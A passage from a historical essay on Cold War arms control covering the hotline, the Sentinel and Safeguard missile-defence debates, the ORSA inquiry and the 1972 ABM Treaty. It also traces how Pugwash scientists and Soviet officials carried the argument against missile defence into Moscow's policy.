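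The Cuban missile crisis began three months later. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took many hours to arrive, and Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one reflected Soviet intentions. On December 12 the United States proposed a direct link in a working paper on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication. The paper warned that misreading the other side's moves in a crisis could provoke a rapid and disproportionate response, which is close to Schelling's argument about the fear of being second, put in diplomatic language. The Soviet Union accepted the idea on April 5, 1963.

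Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, the American and Soviet delegates to the disarmament talks in Geneva, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) on June 20. The White House (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward". The link, which opened on August 30, was a pair of teletype circuits, not the red telephone shown in films. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki.

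The hotline fits Haas's account of how experts gain influence quite well. A shock made leaders notice what they lacked, and specialists had a proposal ready. But the shock mattered more than the expertise. Anyone could see without a theory of stability that letters taking half a day to arrive were a bad way to stop a war, and a magazine editor had reached the same conclusion as the strategists. The experts probably helped mainly by making the response faster. The United States had made its proposal within two months of the crisis, while both leaders were still frightened.

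The hotline was also an easy case, since a teletype line cost little and took nothing away from the armed forces. It did not make the messages calmer. According to Miller, the two governments exchanged twenty messages during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. In one, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson responded by moving the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

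### Sentinel

Missile defence was much harder, because the experts wanted the government not to build something that the Army, many members of Congress and much of industry wanted. The Army had been responsible for missile defence since 1959. According to Doty, the Army pursued it eagerly because it was the only part of the new space business that the Army was allowed to work on.

Wiesner and York made the case against missile defence in an October 1964 *Scientific American* article that was mainly about banning underground nuclear tests. Both had left their government posts by then. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were becoming steadily stronger but less secure, and that no new technology would solve this problem. They thought a successful missile defence would make things worse by upsetting the balance, and that even an unsuccessful one would prompt the other side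 to build more missiles, because its planners would have to assume the defence worked.

The dispute inside the government peaked in January 1967, when President Johnson met McNamara, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and every past and current presidential science adviser and director of defence research. He asked whether a nationwide defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should deploy it. By Doty's account, the scientists all answered no. A minority favoured a thin defence against China, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 but did not yet have long-range missiles.

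The arms controllers had won the argument against a large system wherever they could get a hearing, but in September McNamara announced the thin defence anyway, under the name Sentinel. He spent most of the speech explaining why a large system would only feed the arms race, then said there were "marginal grounds" for a light one. Doty complains that the government never made its real reasoning public. Johnson faced an election the next year, and the Republicans were ready to accuse him of leaving the country undefended.

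Congress approved the money without much debate. The politics changed in 1968, when the Army began acquiring sites for nuclear-armed interceptors near Boston, Chicago and other cities, and residents objected. Many of the scientists who had opposed the system from inside the government had left office by then, and they joined local opposition groups. Near Chicago, physicists from the Argonne National Laboratory helped organise the protests.

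The Army tried to find scientists to defend its Sentinel missile defence system. The Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied against missile defence, reprinted part of a letter from the Secretary of the Army, Stanley Resor, to the Secretary of Defense in its newsletter *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971). Resor wanted somebody to answer the critics, "preferably" scientists outside the government, and promised to help those who might write articles supporting Sentinel.

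### Safeguard and the Senate

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, halted work on Sentinel and ordered a review. On March 14 he announced that the same radars and interceptors, now called Safeguard, would mainly protect Minuteman silos. Nixon had little sympathy for the arms controllers, but he explained their theory on national television, saying that even the heaviest defence of the cities would not prevent a catastrophic number of deaths and that it "might look to an opponent like the prelude to an offensive strategy".

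He was also using their theory against them, since it justified defences around missile silos. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the administration reasoned that there was no strategic argument against defending the deterrent. The opponents could no longer rely on the theory alone, and had to show that this particular system would not protect the silos.

They had also lost their means of influencing policy from inside the government. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators that he had discussed Safeguard with the President's Science Advisory Committee before the decision. But Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, later wrote that Foster brought it to them on March 17, three days after Nixon announced it.

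So the scientists took their case to Congress. All four living former presidential science advisers opposed Safeguard, as did York, the Nobel laureate Hans Bethe and several former heads of the committee's panel on strategic weapons. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, chaired the Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy, which supported the system. Its other leading figures were Nitze and Albert Wohlstetter. Senators had rarely challenged a president over a major weapon, but on August 6, 1969 they split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew added a 51st vote against the amendment.

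Doty separates three questions that senators had to answer. Was Minuteman going to become vulnerable, and did that matter while the United States still had bombers and submarines? If so, would Safeguard protect it? And would the system be worth having for political reasons, whatever its technical merits? The supporters concentrated on the danger to Minuteman and the opponents on the weakness of Safeguard, so the two sides were often arguing about different questions. Hardly anyone seriously examined the administration's political argument that Safeguard would be a bargaining chip in talks with Moscow.

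### How many Minutemen would survive

The numerical dispute was about 1975. The Soviet Union was building a very large missile that Americans called the SS-9. Pentagon officials projected that the Soviets would have 420 by then if they added 50 a year. They assumed each missile would carry three independently aimed five-megaton warheads, for a total of 1,260 warheads against 1,000 Minuteman silos.

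George Rathjens, a chemist at MIT who had worked on weapons evaluation for the government, estimated that at least a quarter of the Minuteman force, or 250 missiles, would survive an attack by these missiles. Wohlstetter put the figure at about 5 per cent, or 50 missiles.

Much of the gap came from different assumptions about a tactic called reprogramming. Some missiles in any large attack will fail, and an attacker who can see at once which ones failed can send replacements only where they are needed, instead of aiming spare warheads at silos more or less blindly. Wohlstetter assumed that the Soviet Union could replace all but 15 per cent of its failures. Rathjens knew of no evidence that the Soviet Union had this technique and did not believe that the United States had it either.

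A simplified example shows why this mattered. Suppose that 80 per cent of the 1,260 warheads work and that each working warhead has a 0.95 chance (the figure Doty attributes to Wohlstetter) of destroying its silo.

| How the attack goes | Minuteman missiles left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No replacements: 740 silos get one warhead and 260 get two | about 193 |
| Every failure replaced: each silo gets one working warhead | about 50 |
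| Every failure replaced, but a working warhead's chance is only 0.8 | about 200 |

If the attacker replaces missiles that fail, the number of surviving silos falls by almost three-quarters, but a modest loss of accuracy reverses the entire reduction. The experts also disagreed about how accurate Soviet warheads would be and how much blast a silo could withstand. Doty says that the calculation required only high school mathematics and that both men would have reached the same answer from the same assumptions. Their disagreement was about Soviet engineering six years ahead, which nobody in Washington could check.

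Garwin thought the Soviet Union would not rely on reprogramming. Computers would have only seconds to pick a reserve missile, work out a new flight path and send the missile its new targets, and some designs might need hours of mechanical adjustment. The United States had considered such a scheme for Minuteman and rejected it. A Soviet planner who wanted to be sure of success would do better to build enough missiles to aim two warheads at every silo.

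Rathjens told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Minuteman would become vulnerable at some time in the 1970s, but that Safeguard would then "buy us very, very little". Its interceptors were useless without a few large radars. Enough Minutemen would survive an attack by a small Soviet force without any defence, while a large force would overwhelm the defence or destroy the radars with some of its many smaller missiles. Garwin, who compared Safeguard to a 200-foot rope for a 300-foot descent, suggested that the range in which it would help might be only about 10 per cent of the Soviet force, a range that would be hard to match even on purpose.

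This seems to have been the better argument, and the Pentagon partly conceded it. In 1970 the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, told Congress that the Soviet threat could be considerably larger than Safeguard could handle, and the department began work on smaller, cheaper radars for the missile fields, as several opponents had recommended. The forecast for 1975 was also wrong. The Soviet Union stopped at roughly 300 SS-9s and began to deploy independently aimed warheads only in the middle of the decade, on newer missiles. But Wohlstetter's concern had some basis, because by the end of the 1970s those newer missiles did threaten the Minuteman silos, as Rathjens had expected they eventually would.

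### The Operations Research Society's inquiry

In November 1969, three months after the vote, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research uses mathematics to improve decisions, originally military ones. Wohlstetter asked the society to look at the vulnerability of Minuteman and said it need not cover the whole range of issues. His opponents, who were not members, declined to take part.

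A six-member committee wrote a report that filled the September 1971 issue of the society's journal. Ten pages were guidelines for analysts, which almost everyone liked. In an appendix of about 70 pages, the committee reviewed the 1969 testimony, approving Wohlstetter's work and criticizing Rathjens, Wiesner, the physicist Steven Weinberg and others. Joseph Alsop reported the verdict in his newspaper column, which appears in *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*. He wrote that Rathjens was guilty of "specific abuses of professional standards" and had left out data that would have weakened his case.

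The committee did find real mistakes. Rathjens admitted he had wrongly accused Wohlstetter of assuming the Soviet Union could replace every failed missile. Howard Margolis, an analyst who wrote a long study of the debate, thought Rathjens had at first overstated how safe Minuteman was. But Margolis added that Rathjens had publicly retreated from this claim two months before the vote, a fact the committee did not mention.

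The criticism was fierce, and some of it came from inside the society. Five members of its governing council opposed publication, objecting that a professional society should not act as a court and that nobody had set ground rules or sent the report to independent referees. The Federation of American Scientists reported that one of the six committee members had been a Pentagon official during the debate, and that Rathjens had earlier removed him from a position of responsibility at another institute. Philip Morse, a co-founder of the society and its first president, threatened to resign.

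The journal printed 19 letters in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). Truman Botts, who ran an association of mathematical societies, praised the society's courage. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, argued that experts may criticise outsiders who use their methods, as statisticians had criticised Alfred Kinsey's surveys of sexual behaviour. The editor pointed out that Rathjens had for years been listed in a directory of scientists with operations analysis among his specialties. These are fair replies to the complaint that the society had no right to judge non-members.

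They don't answer the complaint about substance. Douglas Brooks, a member, wrote that the committee had lost sight of why anyone was counting surviving Minutemen. The count was meant to help planners decide how much extra protection the whole deterrent needed, including the submarines. Near the end of the appendix, the committee conceded that the public debate had failed to deal with this question, but it gave the question less than two pages. According to Edie, the committee had to limit the inquiry somehow. But it chose Wohlstetter's limit, which left out most of the issues on which his opponents had based their case.

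The committee also held the two sides to different standards of proof. Some supporters of Safeguard had suggested that Soviet submarines could explode warheads above the missile fields to "pin down" the Minutemen while other warheads destroyed the bombers on their runways. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky thought this was far beyond Soviet abilities. The committee said that anyone who doubted the tactic had to show that no reasonable version of it would succeed. But it did not require Wohlstetter to show that reprogramming would work, and it spent about nine pages suggesting how it might.

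### What the clash did to the experts' authority

Doty informally counted the reactions of people who knew the subject well. All but one of those who had supported missile defence liked the report, and everyone who had opposed it was critical. Doty had opposed it himself, so his count may not be perfectly even-handed, but nobody seems to have claimed that the inquiry changed an expert's mind. The report did persuade several people with experience in other areas of policy, who read it carefully and concluded that the scientists it criticised had serious failings.

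The White House was pleased. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counsellor to Nixon, wrote to Robert Machol of the society that experts who testified in future would be "considerably more careful". Doty feared that fewer experts would testify, because not many would be willing to have such a body judge them in public. Garwin objected that an inquiry without safeguards could damage the careers of the people it named.

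Doty concedes that by 1969 no expert could count as neutral, and Garwin is an example. The Federation of American Scientists presented him as a non-participant in the debate, and he had stayed out of the public fight over Safeguard. But in March 1968 he and Bethe had published a well-known article in *Scientific American* on how an attacker could defeat a system like Sentinel.

The scientists therefore lost much of their standing as neutral judges. A senator who heard 5 per cent from one professor and 25 per cent from another could choose between them only by deciding whom he trusted, and that usually depended on his politics. In early 1973 Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee. Historians usually connect this with his anger at members who had publicly opposed him on missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

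The scientists who opposed Safeguard failed to stop it, but by dividing the experts in public they made it respectable to vote against such a system. Looking back in *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, Machol called the Senate debate salutary, partly because the public had never before heard the full technical arguments about such a weapon. Senators learned that they could question the Pentagon's engineering and find former Pentagon officials to help them. In 1970 Senator John Stennis, who supported Safeguard, led the move to cut the part that would have defended the whole country.

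### The 1972 treaty

The ABM Treaty was closer to the opponents' views than the 1969 vote had been. Each country promised not to build a defence of its whole territory or lay the basis for one. Each could have one site around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not combine into a wider shield. They also agreed not to develop or test systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each country would check the other's compliance with its own satellites and other means, without interference, and a joint commission would deal with complaints. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice.

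Only the silo site follows directly from the arms controllers' theory, since the capital site protects a city. Moscow already had a defence, and the Soviet government wanted to keep it. A hundred interceptors could do little against an attack by more than a thousand missiles, so the exception hardly weakened deterrence. In 1974 the two countries cut the allowance to one site each. The United States chose the silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota, finished its Safeguard site there in 1975, and shut it down within months.

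The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 in August 1972, three years after it had split evenly over Safeguard. Doves could vote for the first real limit on a strategic weapon, while hawks could tell themselves that Safeguard had worked as a bargaining chip and that the country could now spend its money on offensive missiles. The accompanying Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. According to the historian James Cameron, the two agreements fitted Schelling's idea of arms control well, and in 1985 Schelling complained that negotiators had gone wrong since then. But neither agreement limited how many warheads a missile could carry, even though, by the arms controllers' own calculations, multiple warheads created one of the strongest incentives to strike first.

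## How the ideas reached Soviet experts and leaders

The ABM Treaty also needed a Soviet signature, and in the early 1960s Soviet leaders saw nothing wrong with defending a city against missiles. Their engineers had shot down a ballistic missile in a test in 1961, before the Americans did, and were starting to build a defence system around Moscow that Americans called Galosh. Yet in 1972 Brezhnev signed the treaty, which ruled out a nationwide defence. The American argument had reached Moscow partly through private meetings of scientists.

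### Pugwash and the Doty group

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. The Pugwash conferences that followed were an unofficial dialogue, in which experts from rival states met without formally representing their governments.

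That description fitted the Americans better than the Soviets, who came through the Academy of Sciences. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who helped found Pugwash, recalled in Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* that the first head of the Soviet delegation, the chemist Alexander Topchiev, was the Academy's vice-president. Someone in his position was unlikely to say anything daring in front of foreigners, but he could get people at home to listen.

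Donald Brennan, the editor of the *Daedalus* issue on arms control, attended two Pugwash conferences in England in 1962 and wrote a private account, *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963), of what the Soviet delegates seemed to understand. He reported that General Nikolai Talensky, a Soviet military writer, said his country took very seriously the American theories about protecting missiles by moving them around, and that it now had plenty of mobile weapons. Brennan was unsure about the weapons but believed that the Soviets took the theories seriously. Talensky read no English, so somebody in Moscow must have translated the American literature or talked to him about it.

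Brennan used the opening to try out an argument about inspection. Soviet negotiators objected that foreign inspectors would report where the missiles were. Brennan proposed putting the missiles on vehicles and delaying the inspectors' communications. If a report took six hours to get home and the missile travelled at 30 kilometres an hour, the missile might be 180 kilometres away by the time an enemy could aim at the reported position.

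Brennan also suggested fitting nuclear weapons with combination locks that only a distant headquarters could open, so that a division commander facing defeat couldn't fire his weapons without permission. Talensky replied that the division would have some clever fellow like Edward Teller who could get round the lock. Two other senior Soviet delegates didn't seem to see the point. But Lev Artsimovich, a physicist who worked on fusion power, studied Brennan's sketch for about half a minute and said that the headquarters would become a very attractive target. He was the first Russian Brennan had met who answered such a problem on its substance. Artsimovich and Talensky went home with the sketches in their pockets.

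Western and Soviet participants planned a joint journal on arms control with three British, three American and three Soviet editors. The Soviet editors eventually said that they could not offer a Russian edition for free circulation in the Soviet Union, but they were willing to contribute papers and distribute some copies of the English edition under supervision. The American books on arms control therefore reached only a small number of approved readers, and there was no Soviet public debate for them to influence.

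The delegates were friendlier to another proposal, for a small Soviet–American study group. A committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, whose members included Paul Doty and Henry Kissinger, had been discussing it with Soviet scientists since a conference in Moscow in late 1960. At Cambridge in 1962, Topchiev said the Soviet side was ready and waiting for the Americans. The original plan was for scholars to work together full time, but the group instead held a series of meetings that began in 1964 and continued into the 1970s. Doty led the American side. The Doty group was smaller than a Pugwash conference and kept its discussions private, so the same people could return to an argument after trying it on colleagues at home.

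In its newsletter, Pugwash (1964) said there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a proposal that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, made at the United Nations in 1962. Gromyko suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union keep a minimum deterrent, a small number of missiles, partway through general disarmament. The newsletter cited discussions at a conference in Cambridge that year, but Gromyko spoke within a month of it, which is very fast for a government to adopt a foreign idea. Missile defence is a better test of influence, because it is possible to follow the argument over several years and see who in Moscow resisted it.

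### "Completely crazy"

In January 1964 a Pugwash conference met in Udaipur, India. Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann brought a paper on the dangers of putting missile defences around cities. In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, a 1997 interview, Gell-Mann remembered Carl Kaysen, Kennedy's former adviser, as a third presenter. Out of courtesy, the presenters showed the paper to the Soviet delegation before anyone else.

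Part of the argument concerned exchange ratios, the RAND analysts' term for the cost of a defence compared with the cost of overcoming it. If stopping one more warhead costs $3 million and building one costs $1 million, the attacker can cancel out any new defence for a third of what the defender spent on it. The defender has then spent the money, is no safer, and faces more warheads than before.

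The next morning the Americans had breakfast with the Soviet delegates. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, said Niels Bohr had once remarked that a correct theory in physics now had to be crazy, and that the Americans' paper amply met this requirement. He said people in Moscow stopped him in the street to ask what Soviet science could do to protect them from American missiles. If the government took the Americans' advice, he said, it "would not receive a single vote at the next election". The Americans tried not to laugh, because Soviet elections had only one candidate.

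Adler's article on the arms controllers, *The emergence of cooperation*, has a slightly different story from Herbert York, in which the Soviet delegates suspected a translation error because they couldn't believe that the Americans were arguing against defence. Both stories could be true, and both have probably been embellished in retelling. In both, the idea struck senior Soviet scientists as absurd, although some of them had been talking to American arms controllers for years.

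That summer Gell-Mann was at a physics conference in Dubna, north of Moscow. He told Web of Stories that he was working alone in a cafeteria when he saw Millionshchikov, whose field had nothing to do with the conference, going from table to table, evidently looking for someone. Millionshchikov asked whether Gell-Mann remembered the paper and what he had said about it. Gell-Mann said he would never forget it. "Well, it's not so crazy," Millionshchikov said, and left.

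Gell-Mann concluded that Millionshchikov had come to Dubna only to deliver this message, and that someone had brought the argument to the Soviet establishment. He inferred this from a very short conversation, which he recounted in an interview 33 years later. Still, a Soviet official of that rank had little reason to seek out an American and withdraw an insult unless his colleagues had at least begun to take the paper seriously.

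Not all of the Soviet experts had changed their minds. In October 1964 Talensky published an article arguing that missile defences were purely protective and made an attack less likely. He had been coming to Pugwash for years and knew the American theories, but he disagreed with them.

### A file in the Foreign Ministry

American officials also raised the subject. *On Libya Antimissile defense* (Timerbaev, 2023), a Soviet diplomat's memoir, dates the first official approach to January 16, 1964, less than two weeks before the Udaipur conference. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, and Robert McNamara spoke to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, about both sides giving up missile defences. Other Americans approached a deputy foreign minister and the Soviet scientists who went to Pugwash.

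Timerbaev worked for Kirill Novikov, who ran the ministry's International Organisations Division. Novikov already thought that an effective defence of the whole country was practically impossible and that trying to build one would provoke the United States into adding missiles. He told Timerbaev to keep a file of every American approach. In late 1965 or early 1966, as he was leaving for a holiday, Novikov told Timerbaev to find a good moment to show the foreign minister what they had collected.

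Gromyko grasped the issue at once and asked for a note proposing that the Politburo, the small committee of party leaders that ruled the country, order a full study. Timerbaev brought him the note almost the next day. Gromyko crossed out the agencies' three-month deadline in blue pencil, then signed it.

The note caused an uproar. Aleksandr Shchukin, a leading advocate of the Soviet missile defence programme, called Timerbaev on the government telephone. Shchukin chaired the scientific council of the Military-Industrial Commission, which was in charge of weapons production, and later joined the Soviet delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. He summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked, somewhat sarcastically, how anyone could forbid defence. But on March 18, 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to find out whether an agreement on missile defence was possible, provided that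 it also limited offensive weapons. Foster was unenthusiastic about combining the two.

Timerbaev's memory isn't perfect, since he writes that the United States never built Safeguard, although it finished one site. But if he is broadly right, an influential official in the Foreign Ministry already largely agreed with the Americans, so they didn't have to persuade the ministry. Their approaches gave Novikov something he could take to a minister. A Soviet official would have taken a serious risk by proposing on his own initiative to stop defending Moscow, but he could safely report that the Americans kept raising the subject and that the leadership needed a position.

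The scientists helped in a similar way. In *Reflections 1957-2003*, an interview with Ruth Adams, an American long active in Pugwash, the interviewer singles out Artsimovich and Millionshchikov for their part in the missile defence discussions. As physicists, they could judge an American claim about radars or decoys and repeat it inside the Academy as a technical opinion about whether Galosh was worth the money. This was much safer than repeating an American opinion about Soviet strategy. Doty, Kaysen and George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, also went to Moscow. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, Gell-Mann says that they spoke with fairly high officials and that the idea of a ban caught hold "a little bit" in both governments.

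The Academy's civilian institutes did more of the reading. The most important in these years was the Institute of World Economy and International Relations. Its director, Anushavan Arzumanian, took an active part in Pugwash until his death in July 1965, according to his obituary in Pugwash (1965). Nikolai Inozemtsev, who took over in 1966, had attended the 1962 Cambridge conference. A second institute, for the study of the United States, opened under Georgy Arbatov only at the end of 1967. By then the Politburo had been considering missile defence for almost two years, so Arbatov's staff can't have done much to start the change. They mattered more in the 1970s, when the leadership needed people to explain to party officials and readers why it was negotiating.

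### Glassboro and the change of 1968

The public Soviet position did not change. In February 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told reporters in London that a missile defence might cost more than an offensive system but that its purpose was to save lives. In June he met President Johnson at Glassboro. McNamara told Kosygin there that the United States would respond to Soviet defences by building more offensive missiles, so both countries would spend a great deal and be less safe. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not, which was the argument Millionshchikov had made at the breakfast in Udaipur.

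The Soviet government had already considered the idea before the meeting, and Dobrynin had sounded out Washington in 1966, so Kosygin's response does not prove that three years of discussion had failed. He was refusing to discuss defences by themselves, at a time when the Soviet Union was ahead in building them and well behind in long-range missiles. He was also wary of nuclear war. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains a 1995 study by the BDM Corporation, a Pentagon contractor, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, along with related testimony. In that testimony, witnesses say that Kosygin forbade officials even to discuss striking first to forestall an American attack.

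A month after Glassboro, Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the Politburo member Mikhail Suslov urging the leadership to accept the American proposal. Sakharov had worked on weapons in a closed city and was not part of the Pugwash circle. The interviewer who spoke to Adams noticed that Sakharov, in his memoirs, seemed unaware that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov shared his view. His case suggests that a physicist who knew enough about warheads could work out the weakness of missile defences without an American to explain it, although he was writing in response to an American offer.

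On June 27, 1968 Gromyko told the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that his government was ready to discuss limits on both offensive weapons and missile defences. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged messages, and on July 1, the day the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, they announced that talks would begin soon. In August the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia, which delayed the talks until late 1969.

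No known document shows why Soviet leaders changed their minds when they did. The Soviet missile force was catching up, Galosh was expensive and easy to overcome, and the United States had just decided to build Sentinel. The experts' argument explains better than these circumstances why the leaders came to treat offence and defence as parts of the same problem. A government that only wanted to save money could have stopped work on Galosh without saying anything to the Americans.

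One adviser, Mstislav Keldysh, probably did matter. Former officials in the BDM study said that Brezhnev, the party leader, came to rely heavily on Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, for guidance on strategic policy. Keldysh opposed large investments in missile defence and favoured arms control and missiles that could survive an attack, which were nearly the same positions that American arms controllers held. The American argument could have passed from the Pugwash meetings through Millionshchikov, Keldysh's deputy at the Academy, to Keldysh and then to Brezhnev, but this is a guess.

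### Why access was hard and influence large

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has done the most to explain how foreign scientists could affect Soviet policy. In the United States, a scientist who lost an argument in the White House could take it to senators, newspapers and town meetings, as the opponents of Safeguard did. His rivals could do the same, and a well-organised campaign against a weapon might end in a tied vote. The Soviet Union had no independent legislature or free press, so a foreigner, or a Soviet scientist with a foreign idea, had to reach one of the few people who could speak to the leadership. But if the leadership agreed, opponents had no one else to appeal to.

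For about two years, Novikov could do nothing except collect papers for the file in the Foreign Ministry and wait. Once Gromyko signed the note, a question that had been almost unthinkable quickly went before the Politburo, and all Shchukin could do was invite a junior diplomat to the Kremlin and be sarcastic to him.

The Soviet system was not centralised in everything, though. The men BDM analysts interviewed said that in Brezhnev's later years the leadership mostly approved whatever the heads of the weapons industries wanted. Design bureaus built several missiles for the same job, and when someone proposed cutting the number, industry officials objected that this would cause unemployment. Centralisation gave the experts a chance to influence diplomacy and the fate of one large, unsuccessful defensive system, but much less influence over the factories that made offensive missiles.

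### Velikhov's committee

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 interrupted most official contact on nuclear weapons. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, says in *When Soviet and American Scientists Worked Together*, from To Save the World, that people on both sides felt some contact had to continue, partly to prevent the accidental use of nuclear weapons. The Academy of Sciences set up a committee of Soviet scientists against nuclear war, with the physicist Evgeny Velikhov as its first chairman.

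Velikhov had better access to the leadership than Artsimovich had ever had. In a conversation with Richard Garwin in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, Sagdeev says that Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from 1982 to 1984, brought Velikhov into working groups the Politburo had organised. Velikhov also encouraged Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, to sign letters to Garwin and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Garwin, who had criticised the Sentinel missile defence system in the 1960s, was now arguing with Soviet colleagues about the same problem.

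In March 1983 President Reagan had called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". He asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them, roughly what Kosygin had said at Glassboro. This time Soviet scientists replied that a defence would encourage a first strike and that the other side could defeat it cheaply. Velikhov's committee studied ways to defeat such a defence, such as decoys, missiles that finished burning before a laser could hit them, and attacks on the defence's satellites. It recommended what it called an asymmetric response, in which the Soviet Union would use these cheaper methods instead of building its own space defence.

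Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, finds that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in Moscow on several issues in the 1980s, including missile defence. On missile defence, that success was slow and incomplete. The defence industry still got approval for large space weapons programmes, and at Reykjavik in October 1986 Gorbachev let a sweeping disarmament agreement fail because Reagan would not confine his missile defence plan to the laboratory. Gorbachev kept limits on that plan as a condition for a treaty on missiles in Europe until February 1987, though someone who expected the defence to fail should not have set that condition at all.

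Evangelista also examines nuclear testing. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. American officials objected that they could not be sure of detecting small Soviet explosions from far away. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near each country's main test site. By July American seismologists were recording seismic data in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site.

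Soviet negotiators had for decades treated such monitoring as a cover for spying, but now a private American group was doing it at an academician's invitation. The project did not persuade the Reagan administration to stop testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. But it showed that Soviet leaders would accept foreign instruments and technicians near a secret military site, so American officials could no longer argue that Moscow would never allow them.

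Gorbachev had his own reasons to listen to the scientists, who gave him a respectable technical case for things he wanted to do. Snyder (1988) argues that Gorbachev and his allies put forward strategic concepts that helped their programme at home, which needed a larger role in the world economy and a less costly military. They still thought America was innately hostile, but believed that Soviet restraint and concessions could make it less aggressive. Gorbachev also said that neither country could be secure unless the other was too.

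Evangelista found that the scientists' influence declined as the Soviet system opened up. After 1989 transnational groups had more freedom to promote their policies but less success in getting the government to carry them out, because everyone else had gained the same freedom and persuading one leader was no longer enough. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis on American–Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s, describes a similar decline. Contacts from the Cold War helped the early programmes succeed, but then the Russian scientists ran short of money, and competing bureaucratic interests deepened the divisions among them.

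### Whether Moscow believed in mutual assured destruction

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler argues that Soviet leaders accepted a basis for negotiation but did not adopt American doctrine. Many Americans had assumed that by signing the ABM Treaty the Soviet government accepted mutual assured destruction, and they felt cheated when it went on building large missiles. Whether even Adler's more modest claim is right depends on what Soviet leaders thought nuclear weapons could do.

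The sceptics could quote plenty of Soviet military writing. The standard textbook, *Military Strategy*, edited by Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky and first published in 1962, discussed how to fight and win a nuclear war and treated defence of the homeland as an ordinary military task. In 1976 a panel of outside critics known as Team B, led by the historian Richard Pipes, told American intelligence that it had underestimated Soviet ambitions. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) quotes the intelligence estimates that followed, according to which the Soviet Union rejected "notions of strategic stability and sufficiency" and saw mutual assured destruction as neither desirable nor lasting.

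Other American specialists, such as Raymond Garthoff, thought that Soviet leaders had accepted deterrence since the 1960s. They pointed out that officers have to write about winning wars whatever the political leadership believes. John Hines, who had analyzed Soviet strategy for the US government, found the dispute so bitter that both sides attacked anyone who called the evidence ambiguous. When the Cold War ended, he went to Moscow to interview the people who had made the decisions, which led to the BDM study.

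Burr and Savranskaya report that by the late 1960s, Soviet officials accepted that nuclear forces had a deterrent role. A Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In 1972, the year of the treaty, Soviet leaders took part in an exercise that began with a briefing on an American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general recalled that when Brezhnev was asked to push a button, he trembled and asked whether this was definitely an exercise.

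But the same officials wanted superiority in long-range missiles and did not think the balance was stable. Nearly all of them believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike. They kept the option of attacking an enemy who was about to launch (pre-emption) until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) describes a "very simple concept of deterrence" alongside a military preference for striking first and deep pessimism about whether that would work. It also reports that what American governments said or did had rather little effect on the Soviet build-up.

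*The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), by Brendan Green and Austin Long, uses Warsaw Pact archives and recollections to argue that Soviet leaders doubted whether their ability to retaliate would last, because American missiles, submarine-hunting and plans for attacking command posts kept improving. On this view, the Soviet Union spent heavily on mobile missiles, bunkers and emergency communications because its leaders did not believe that mutual destruction was assured.

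Retired generals may misremember, and an officer of a defeated state has reason to say that his side was only defending itself. Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office paid for the BDM study, was not convinced that industrialists had decided the size of the force. But the same officers admitted to seeking superiority and planning pre-emption, which did not flatter them. Documents from the time also support their account. Podvig used Soviet archives to show that the missile force of the 1970s lacked the capability Americans had feared, which was to destroy most American missiles and survive the reply.

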